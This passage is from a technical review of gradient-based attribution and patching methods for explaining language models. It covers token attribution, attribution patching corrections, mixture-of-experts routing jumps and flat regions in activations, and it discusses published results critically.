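After this correction, random scores no longer look good when the test keeps the important tokens. Across five datasets, they averaged 0.43 on one model and 0.37 on the other, while the best methods reached 0.51 and 0.47. The removal test gave weaker results. Integrated Gradients beat random scores on one model, 0.86 to 0.78, and tied with them at 0.50 on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about 50%. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the attributions rank the top tokens in the wrong order or the model needs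 more context before any token is useful. The correction also keeps the zero embeddings, so the test still runs the model on inputs that no text can produce.

### Second-order terms

The gradient can be close to 0 for a token that matters, as in the loan example. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to fix this with the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. (Similar corrections exist for a model's internal components.) By default, the HETA score of token i is

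Mᵢ · (½Sᵢ + ½Iᵢ)

Here Mᵢ is the share of attention that flows from the token to the output, Sᵢ is the size of the second derivatives for the token's embedding, and Iᵢ is the change in the model's predicted probabilities when a mask replaces the token. The score is never negative, so it can't show whether a token raised or lowered the output.

Pramanik and colleagues motivate the second term with the function log(1 + eᶻ), which is nearly flat when z is far below 0 but rises at larger z. Second derivatives don't help much in the flat part, because they are also close to 0 there. At z = −10, both the first and the second derivative are about 0.000045. If z rises to 2, the second-order Taylor estimate of the change is 0.004, but the true change is 2.13. The exact Taylor formula, which Pramanik and colleagues quote, uses the Hessian at an unknown point between the two inputs, whereas HETA calculates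 it at the input.

Sᵢ also leaves out interactions between tokens, because it includes only second derivatives within one token's embedding. In the "not bad" example, the second derivatives of f with respect to a alone and b alone are both 0, so S is 0 for both words. The effect of "not" on "bad" appears only in the mixed derivative, which is 1.5. Under g, S is still 0 for "not" but 3 for "bad". The term therefore misses the negation and also depends on outputs at points between real phrases.

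Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, in a task that separates related words with distracting sentences, HETA scored 10.3 on the removal test, while the next best method scored 2.05. The researchers used the versions of the tests without Huang and Chan's correction, so the gap may partly reflect how much text each method kept or removed. HETA also has an advantage because Iᵢ is the effect of masking a token, which is close to what the tests measure.

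A further test used 2,000 paragraphs that join an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. The score is the share of the attribution that falls on relevant tokens in the science passage, minus the share that falls on the story. Since the shares add up to 1, the score must lie between −1 and 1, so the stated formula can't have produced the 4.25 to 5.10 that the paper reports for HETA. HETA may still be useful, since masking a token is a sound measurement, but these results are weak evidence for the second-order term.

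Approximating second-order information can take little compute. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a small change in an embedding shifts the probabilities of all possible next tokens. This shift is 0 when nothing changes and can't be negative, so its gradient at the input is always 0 and the leading term is second-order. The paper's Fisher Scope approximates that term with a single backward pass. In tests that removed tokens, Fisher Scope and a related score did better than older gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Gradients can therefore help rank tokens for removal, although the scores describe only infinitesimal changes.

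### A comparison on one model

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared ten attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks were completing factual statements, answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and judging the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb). They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, which should lower the probability of the correct next token. In a separate test, they zeroed all the other tokens instead, which should leave that probability high. The figures below are the second result minus the first, averaged over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

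| Method | Factual statements | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times embedding | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The last method, which the paper introduces, starts with the direction that raises the correct token's logit and traces it backward through the network, using a linear approximation of each layer.

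The plain gradient did no better than random scores on SQuAD and IMDb, consistent with its poor win rates in Basu and Chakraborty's tests. Integrated Gradients did far better, even though its path runs through inputs that no text can produce. Its scores can therefore be useful despite the problem in the "not bad" example, at least for finding the tokens whose removal matters most. Part of its advantage may come from the test. If the baseline is the zero embedding, a common choice for text, Integrated Gradients and the test compare the input with the same artificial point.

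The size of the advantage also depends on the test. In the version of Huang and Chan's test that keeps the important tokens, Integrated Gradients beats random scores on IMDb reviews by at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged attention, which needs no gradients, did better than Integrated Gradients on all three of Jantsch and colleagues' tasks.

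## Estimating the effect of internal components with gradients

Researchers also attribute outputs to components inside a language model, such as neurons and attention heads (units that carry information from one token's position to another). The most direct method is activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and let the later layers recompute the output. For example, a language model usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The second prompt could be the same sentence with the names swapped. If copying a head's activation from that run makes "Mary" much less likely, the head helps to choose the name.

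Let a be the component's activation on the first prompt and a′ its activation on the second. Let M be the output score as a function of this activation, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Then

effect = M(a′) − M(a)

The effect of patching a component is a difference between two outputs, so it is exact whether or not the model is smooth. But every component needs its own run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons to patch in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a 1,024-token prompt, because each neuron counts separately at each token.

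Attribution patching estimates the effect from the gradient:

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

This method applies the Taylor estimate to an activation instead of an input. Two forward runs and one backward pass give the estimates for all components at once. But the replacement activation a′ is often far from the original activation a, which can make the estimate unreliable.

### Saturated attention

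An attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vector of each available token. Each comparison gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. With only two tokens, the weight on the first follows the logistic curve from the loan example, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the first token's score minus the second's.

Suppose the head prefers the first position by 10 logits, so its weight there is 0.99995. A patch to the query shifts the difference by 20 in favor of the second position, and the weight on the first falls to 0.00005. The slope at z = 10 is only 0.000045, so the gradient estimate of the fall is 20 × 0.000045 ≈ 0.0009, about 1,100 times smaller than the true fall. If the first position holds the name the model should output, this query may determine the answer, yet attribution patching would rank it near the bottom.

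Kramár and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of such failures and proposed a repaired method, AtP\*. For queries and keys, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model:

estimated effect = (new weights − old weights) · ∂M/∂weights

In the example, the first factor is now correct, so any remaining error arises after the softmax. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two ordinary runs. On one set of prompts with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it removed most of the serious underestimates among attention components.

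### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through one later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, only 10% off, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

AtP\* deals with this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. If the model has L layers and I₁ to I_L are the estimates with each layer blocked, the score is

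(|I₁| + |I₂| + … + |I_L|) / (L − 1)

In a 12-layer model, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, blocking the later layer gives 1.00, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is 1.10/11 = 0.10. It matches the true effect only by coincidence, since a 24-layer model would give 0.05, but it keeps the neuron from dropping out of the ranking. The method requires one backward pass per layer.

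The evidence is mixed on whether this kind of cancellation causes the misses in practice. Kramár and colleagues highlight three components whose ranks improved drastically. In two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits the explanation. The third had no direct effect, although positive and negative indirect effects could still have cancelled. Effects can also cancel across prompts, so Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of their estimates.

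They recommend using attribution patching only as a filter, then checking the highest-ranked components with activation patching. This check catches overestimated effects but not components that the filter missed. To bound how large the missed effects could be, they patch random groups of low-ranked components together.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyze the error more generally. With δ = a′ − a and H the Hessian of M at a, they split it into a curvature term and a remainder:

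error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder, with |remainder| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6

Here L₃ is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes along the patch. Their correction adds the curvature term to the estimate. Differentiating ∇M · δ once more gives this term without computing the full Hessian, and the whole calculation takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

The size of the curvature term relative to the first estimate gives a reliability score:

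R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|)

A score near 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and about two thirds of those were false alarms.

For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each:

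estimate = Σ [ ∇M(aₖ) · δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²) ], summed over the K starting points aₖ

This reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². For the saturated head, with the attention weight as the output, the method gives these results:

| Method | Predicted change in weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.0009 |
| Correction, 1 step | −0.010 |
| Correction, 2 steps | −2.50 |
| Correction, 5 steps | −0.86 |
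| Correction, 10 steps | −1.00 |
| Activation patching | −1.00 |

The reliability score is 10, so the method correctly flags the head. But a single correction still recovers only 1% of the effect, and two steps overshoot badly because the second starts at the steepest point of the curve. One extra run of the model would give the exact effect.

### Results by model

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on several tasks, including choosing between names and completing factual statements. The figures below are average errors for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, expressed as percentages of the range of true effects. The last column shows the errors from integrating the gradient along the same patch, one head at a time.

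| Model | Task | Attribution patching | 1 step | 5 steps | Integrated Gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
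| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |
| Gemma-2-9B | Facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too costly |

The correction works well for names, except with a single step on Pythia, where it more than doubled the error. It reduces the error much less for facts. Going from one step to five reduces the bound on the remainder 25-fold, but the error on Gemma-2-9B hardly changed. The remaining errors don't behave like the remainder of a smooth function, and their cause is unclear. The paper also reports that one correction reduces the error for attention heads by 72% to 90%, but that range is for the typical head. In Gemma-2-2B, the reduction was 90% for the typical head and 17% for the five most important heads on factual statements.

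Better estimates can change which heads a researcher includes in a circuit, the set of components that together produce a behavior. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 detects repeated names. It has the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32. The correction moved it up to 12th and raised the overlap between the estimated and true top 20 heads from 95% to 100%. On another GPT-2 task, in which the model must produce a later year than the one in the prompt, the five-step version raised the overlap for the top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%.

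### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component and not from the component's own activation function. For a neuron with input z and output f(z), the chain rule separates the two sources:

d²M/dz² = M′ · f″(z) + M″ · f′(z)²

Here M′ and M″ are derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. The first term comes from the neuron's activation function and the second from the later layers. Zhang and Wang compared the total on the left with f″(z) alone. The total was 2 to 66 times larger across three model families, and its correlation with f″(z) was 0.04. Correcting with f″(z) gave errors above 750%.

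This is weak support for the conclusion, because f″(z) alone leaves out the factor M′, which differs from neuron to neuron. The paper contains a better test, which compares patching a neuron's input with patching its output. Both have the same true effect and pass through the same later layers, but in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the median error of attribution patching was 35.4% for inputs and only 6.2% for outputs. Only the activation function lies between a neuron's input and output, so it seems to cause most of the error for neurons. The conclusion is more plausible for the outputs of attention heads.

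On attention heads in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang's correction reduced the error by 77%, against 34% for their own version of AtP\*. But they patched the heads' outputs, which come after the softmax, so the comparison doesn't test the main repair in AtP\*, which is for queries and keys.

### Where the smoothness bound held

To check the bound on the remainder, Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ by measuring the curvature at the start, middle and end of each patch. The bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the GPT-2 failures were in the first layer.

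Three measurements can miss a steep change completely. In the saturated head, they fall at z = 10, 0 and −10, where the curvature is almost 0, so the estimated bound on the remainder is 0.006. The actual remainder after one correction is 0.99. A valid L₃ for this patch gives a bound of about 15, which is too loose to be useful for a weight between 0 and 1.

A different approach is to measure some of the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a sample of components exactly and add the sample's median error to the estimates they did not check. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time for exact patches of the highest-ranked components. This correction works because many errors on one prompt have the same sign. For average effects over many factual prompts, corrections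 learned from earlier prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79%. The method does not assume anything about curvature, so in principle it can also correct errors caused by jumps.

### Jumps from expert routing

Many recent language models are truly discontinuous because they use mixture-of-experts layers. In each of these layers, a router scores many small networks, called experts, and runs only the k with the highest scores. Suppose k = 1, the scores are 2.0 and 1.9, and the experts' outputs are 1 and 5. Raising the second score by 0.2 changes the layer's output from 1 to 5, but the gradient with respect to the scores is 0. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes the choice of experts as piecewise constant in the router scores, like the output of a decision tree. Exact ties almost never occur, but *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that tiny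 changes can switch the experts for any input close to a tie.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how changes in expert routing affect Integrated Gradients over input tokens in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. With 20, 50 and 200 points on the path, the attributions' median error was 56%, 121% and 47% of the true difference in output. When Nguyen kept the experts chosen at the real input for the whole path, the error fell steadily from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200. Even with routing recomputed, the attributions were still useful for ranking tokens, beating random rankings for 91% of output tokens in a test that deleted the top-ranked tokens.

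Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, isolated the jumps inside two current models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma4. They replaced one active expert in each of two or three layers and used Zhang and Wang's five-step method to predict the change in the logit difference between two answers. They then repeated the test with the choice of experts in other layers fixed, but let the weights on those experts change.

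| | Qwen3.6, free choice | Qwen3.6, fixed | Gemma4, free choice | Gemma4, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the true effect | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Average error of the prediction | 0.0553 | 0.0002 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |

The effects were almost as large with the choices fixed, but the error nearly vanished. Using 20 steps instead of 5 did not help with free choice. On a subset of the tests, the error on Qwen3.6 stayed at 0.0569. This is strong evidence that the jumps cause the error, because the total effect has two parts:

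M(a′) − M(a) = integral of the slope along the path + sum of the jumps

Adding steps improves only the first part. In a tree ensemble, all of the change is in the second.

Xu and colleagues estimate the missing part by recording each expert's output and predicting which experts later layers would choose after the patch. This reduced the error by 60% to 63% on Qwen3.6 and by 22% to 47% on Gemma4. The method isn't yet practical, because it took about 112 seconds for 32 patches on Qwen3.6, while running the patched model took 2.3 seconds. In an earlier test at lower numerical precision, it reduced the error by only 6% and 14%.

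*RouterInterp* (2026) avoids the jump by explaining how far an expert's score is from the cutoff for selection. This margin is continuous, so gradients can show what pushes an expert toward selection. But as with the logit in the loan example, these gradients don't show how much the output changes when the expert crosses the cutoff.

### Jumps in sparse features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers describe activations with sparse features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few features out of a list of thousands. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the rules for two common types, where u is a feature's raw score:

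JumpReLU: the feature's value is u if u > τ, and 0 otherwise

Top-k: the feature's value is u if u is among the k largest scores, and 0 otherwise

With τ = 0.5, a feature with a raw score of 0.49 has a value of 0 and a gradient of 0, but raising the score to 0.51 raises the value to 0.51. At 0.51, the gradient predicts that lowering the score by 0.02 will reduce the value by 0.02, but the value actually falls by 0.51.

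Features often cross such cutoffs in ordinary use. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked which top-k features in GPT-2 stayed active. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% switched off, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Raising k from 32 to 128 made the reconstructed activations more accurate but lowered the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase from 64.5% to 49.7%. They did not measure how much these switches change the model's output, so the results don't show how much error the crossings cause in attributions.

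Zhang and Wang tested their correction on JumpReLU features in GPT-2, where it reduced the average error by 81% to 86%. Attribution patching was already very accurate there, correlating with the true effects at 0.9996 or higher. The test probably provides little evidence about jumps, because changing an active feature's value affects only the layers after it, which are smooth in GPT-2, and doesn't involve the threshold that determines whether the feature is active. Zhang and Wang leave the error from the autoencoder's own rule to future work.

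### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get exact linear attributions by changing the model they explain. They train sparse JumpReLU features to imitate the layers that contain the model's neurons. For one prompt, they then freeze the attention weights and the scaling factors in the normalization layers at the values the model computed, and add a correction wherever the features' imitation is off. The raw score of each feature is now a plain sum over earlier parts of the network:

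raw score of feature t = Σ (value of s) × (weight from s to t)

where s runs over the earlier features, the input tokens and the corrections. The terms of this sum are the edges of an attribution graph, which traces the output back to the prompt.

The corrections guarantee that the new model gives the same output as the real model on this prompt, so the matching output isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the new model to a Taylor approximation. When they changed features in the real model, the effects were mostly in the direction the graphs predicted. The features also still have thresholds, and a graph contains only active features, so a feature just below its threshold doesn't appear, even if a small change to the prompt would activate it.

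Freezing attention also leaves out why a head attends to a particular position. For the saturated head, the graph would show what the head copies from the first position but not how the query helped select that position. In one example, a model completes the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The graph traces "DAG" to the last three words and shows almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly through the attention weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same technique, likewise states that its direct effects are exact but exclude effects on attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group as the acronym example, explains attention patterns by interactions between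 features and adds these interactions to the graphs.

### Learning the scores

Instead of correcting a gradient taken at one point, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the scores by training. Each component has a score s, which starts at 0. At every training step, the method picks a random number k of components to keep and turns the scores into shares:

share kept = 1/(1 + e^(−(s + c))), with c chosen so that the shares add up to k

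If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their shares are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k = 2. The method uses these shares to mix each component's ordinary activation with its activation on a second prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because k varies, the scores must rank the components well for both small and large sets.

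Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step amounts to multiplying a gradient by the difference between the two activations, as attribution patching does. The expected result of that step is a form of Integrated Gradients. Further training can correct a bad first estimate because it uses outputs produced by changing many components together and by large amounts. The method can therefore find components that matter only in combination, which patching components one at a time would miss.

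The method leads the public ranking of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with a score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, patches the rest, and measures how much of the original logit difference remains, averaged over sets of different sizes. A set that behaved exactly like the full model would score 1, so 5.6 means the chosen components produce a much larger logit difference toward the right answer than the full model does. Arora and colleagues trained the method to maximize this logit difference and acknowledge the flaw in the measure. They therefore also report how often the kept components give the right answer, which cannot exceed 100%, and the method also does well on this measure.

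The method learns the scores from many pairs of prompts, so they describe a task and are not a local explanation of one output. Arora and colleagues also applied the method to weights, to find which fine-tuning changes taught Llama-3.1-8B to refuse requests. Restoring the top-ranked 1% of weights to their earlier values removed the refusals and left the model's other abilities intact.

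## Flat regions and sharp boundaries in language-model activations

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes in proportion as one activation moves toward another. Several groups have tested this by moving an activation in small steps and recording the output at each step. In most of the language models they examined, the output hardly changes at first, then changes abruptly, and then hardly changes again.

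### From one prompt to another

At each token's position, a transformer maintains a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, recorded this vector at the last token of two prompts, after the first layer. Call the two vectors A and B. They then ran the first prompt with A replaced by a mixture of the two, using 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved:

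d(α) = ‖F(A + α(B − A)) − F(A)‖

Here F is the rest of the model. If F were linear between A and B, d would rise in a straight line.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" instead of "very". In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, d stayed low, rose sharply and then levelled off. The difference between the logits of the two predicted next words followed a similar curve, so the change also affected the prediction. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions.

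They repeated the measurement with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts on five models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with up to 7 billion parameters. The typical curve was sharper in larger models. Models with random weights produced nearly straight curves, and the curves sharpened during training, so the architecture alone does not produce stable regions.

These models consist of smooth functions, so the boundaries are steep but continuous changes. Between two dissimilar prompts, the output typically crossed a single boundary while hundreds or thousands of gates (units that control how much of a signal passes) changed sign in the last layer, so a boundary does not mark the point where one unit switches.

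One exception to this pattern was the pair "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Its curve was close to a straight line, which suggests that both activations lie in the same region. A gradient should work reasonably well for comparing such prompts. But the dissimilar prompts also differed only in their last word, so a small edit to the text does not guarantee a small change inside the model. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models.

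Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and did not explain why. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found flat regions in Gemma-2-9B by rotating activations while keeping their length constant, instead of mixing two activations along a straight line. Whether Gemma shows flat regions may therefore depend on the model version or the method.

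### How layers build a flat region

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations in the smallest GPT-2 model toward random directions. The model's predicted probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves an activation by 68% of its length. Randomly generated vectors had no such flat region around them.

*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that flat regions in GPT-2 Large form gradually, with each layer flattening them further and sharpening the boundary. This was mainly caused by the MLPs, the parts of each layer that contain its neurons. The derivatives of the MLPs' outputs were small in the flat regions and spiked at the boundary. Holding those outputs constant removed the flat regions, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Saturated attention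 therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause, although this evidence comes from example prompts in one model.

The chain rule shows how a mild effect in each layer can build up. Suppose t is the fraction of the way from A to B, and each layer changes it to

s(t) = ½t + ½(3t² − 2t³)

This curve maps 0, ½ and 1 to themselves. Its slope is 0.5 at both ends and 1.25 in the middle, and these slopes multiply from layer to layer.

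| Layers | Slope at A | Slope at the midpoint | True change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 9.3 | 1 |

After ten layers, a gradient at A underestimates the full change by a factor of about 1,000, and a gradient at the midpoint overestimates it by a factor of 9. Real layers are less regular than this, but the example suggests gradients should be more accurate late in a network, where few layers remain.

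### Barriers between natural activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved activations around a circle, so that every point had the same length:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x is an activation, x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and u is a direction perpendicular to x. They passed the circle through several layers and measured its speed, which is how far the output moves per unit of angle. Compared with the surroundings, the layers squeeze nearby activations together where the speed is low and pull them apart where it is high.

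When the circle passed through two activations from real text, the speed was low near each and high between them. Finlayson and colleagues call the low-speed regions basins and the peak between them a barrier. They then tried synthetic activations with similar statistics, either drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations or made by shuffling each coordinate among real activations. Two synthetic activations generally shared one basin, with no barrier between them.

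Barrier height was enough to tell natural pairs from synthetic ones. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random synthetic pair. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Synthetic activations | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Shuffled coordinates | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

Speed measured over a single layer did not separate natural from synthetic activations, which fits the gradual build-up in GPT-2 Large.

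Finlayson and colleagues describe the basins as attracting, meaning later layers pull activations into them. The speed measurements don't establish this, because a region can be slow compared with its surroundings and still spread activations apart. They get better evidence by following synthetic activations through the network. These often shrank at first, while natural activations grew, but after more layers the synthetic ones grew at nearly the same rate as the natural ones. This suggests that the layers move synthetic activations toward natural regions, although two vectors can grow at the same rate without being in the same region.

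The natural pairs were also random. Finlayson and colleagues expect more complex results when the same token appears in slightly different contexts, a comparison that many explanations require.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that activations built from sparse autoencoder features lack flat regions like those around real activations. An experiment that edits features may therefore make a model look more sensitive to small changes than it is on ordinary text.

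### The distance to a boundary

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that the output changed sooner when they moved an activation toward another real activation than when they moved it in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, because differences between the baselines may explain much of it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim returned to the question with better controls. They measured the angle at which the response first crosses a threshold, for two directions separately and for mixtures of them, and fitted the exponent p in

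(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

Here α₁ and α₂ are the threshold angles for the two directions, φ sets the mixture, and α is the mixture's threshold angle. If p is 2, mixing makes no difference once each direction is scaled by its own threshold. If p is larger, a mixture has to go further than either direction alone.

The median p was 2.30 for directions that represent a concept, such as the average difference between sentences about "he" and "she". It was 2.02 both for random directions and for averaged differences between unrelated real activations. The exponent for concept directions stayed above 2 in all six models. The effect is small, though. For an even mixture of two directions with equal thresholds, the formula gives

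sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

which is 1.05 when p is 2.3, so the mixture has to go only about 5% further. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as error correction, in which a model suppresses noise but responds to meaningful features. They acknowledge that flat regions could also reflect some other kind of learned robustness.

### Steering across a boundary

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. Finlayson and colleagues made a vector for switching from English to Chinese by subtracting the average activation on English Wikipedia from the average on Chinese Wikipedia. Along this direction, English and Chinese activations lay in separate basins, and the model's next token changed from English to Chinese as the activation moved from one to the other. Greek had a third basin. The researchers saw similar pairs of regions for refusing and complying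 with requests.

If steering works by crossing a boundary, a fixed vector will sometimes stop short of the right basin or overshoot it. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose a strength for each token by scanning along the steering direction and stopping where the speed was lowest in the next basin. They compared this with a fixed strength on 10,000 tokens each of English Wikipedia and other web text. The figures are the percentages of next tokens in Chinese or another language, excluding neutral tokens such as punctuation.

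| Strength | Wikipedia, Chinese | Wikipedia, other | Web, Chinese | Web, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Chosen by basin | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

The paper's headline improvements, 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones, are relative changes on the web text. On Wikipedia they are about 6% and 1.5%. Basins help predict how far to steer, but on Wikipedia most of the possible improvement over a tuned fixed strength is still unrealized. The scan uses the model's response at many points along the direction. The slope at the starting point would not show where the next basin is.

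### What a gradient inside a flat region predicts

If an activation lies in a flat region, its gradient should be a poor guide to the output across the boundary. This would do limited harm if small gradients understated every effect by the same factor, because the components would still be ranked correctly. But the gradient also depends on how gradual each boundary is. Suppose the output follows a logistic curve as each of two components moves from its original value (0) to its replacement (1). The first component has a steep boundary at 0.5 (steepness k = 20), and the second has a gentle boundary at 1.5 (k = 5), beyond the replacement.

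| Component | Gradient estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steep boundary at 0.5 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |
| Gentle boundary at 1.5 | 0.0028 | 0.075 |

The gradient ranks the second component three times higher, although its true effect is 13 times smaller.

Neither Janiak and colleagues nor Finlayson and colleagues measured the quality of explanations, so we need other experiments to find out whether this happens in practice. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to a direct test with Qwen3-32B in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They paired each of 399 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly with six rewrites, based on transformations from the RUPBench benchmark. The model answered 193 of the 2,394 rewrites incorrectly.

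The margin is the logit of the correct option minus the logit of another option, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues used a Taylor expansion to estimate the margin after each rewrite of the question, based on the gradient for the original question halfway through the network and the change in the last token's activation. The estimate predicted almost none of the wrong answers. It ranked rewrites by risk with an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the original margin alone, which contains no information about the rewrite.

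Flat regions would produce this result, but so might the estimate's use of only the last token's activation, because a rewrite changes the activations at many tokens. Hu and colleagues separated the gradient's error from the error of leaving out the other tokens at layer 54 of 64, using a different set of questions. Replacing the last token's activation changed the margin by 0.90 on average, and the gradient estimate of that change was off by 0.18. The effect of the replacement differed from that of the whole rewrite by 0.39. So the gradient was fairly accurate at this layer, and leaving out the other tokens caused more of the error. They did not separate the two errors at the halfway point, where the gradient estimate failed.

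Gradients can still be useful in GPT-2 Large, at least for the residual stream, even though the model has flat regions. *RelP* (2025) compared gradient-based attribution patching with activation patching on 100 prompts from the task of choosing between names. The correlation was 0.740 for the residual stream, 0.461 for attention outputs and 0.006 for MLP outputs. However, the prompts resemble each other, so some of the patches may stay within one region.

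Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) used gradients to predict the largest effect that patching part of an activation could have, and compared this prediction with the effects of patches trained to have a large effect (*Whose Effect Is It?*). At the last activation before the output, no trained patch's effect was significantly above the predicted maximum, except in Gemma-2 models. Inside the network, at least one of three trained patches exceeded it at 4,894 of 18,221 places. They also predicted how much more a patch along a single direction could change the output there than a patch of the whole activation. These predictions had an average rank correlation of only 0.62 with the results for trained directions. Together with Hu and colleagues' findings, these results support using gradients in late layers and being more careful with them in early ones, where the flat regions are most pronounced.

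### Flat steps caused by rounding

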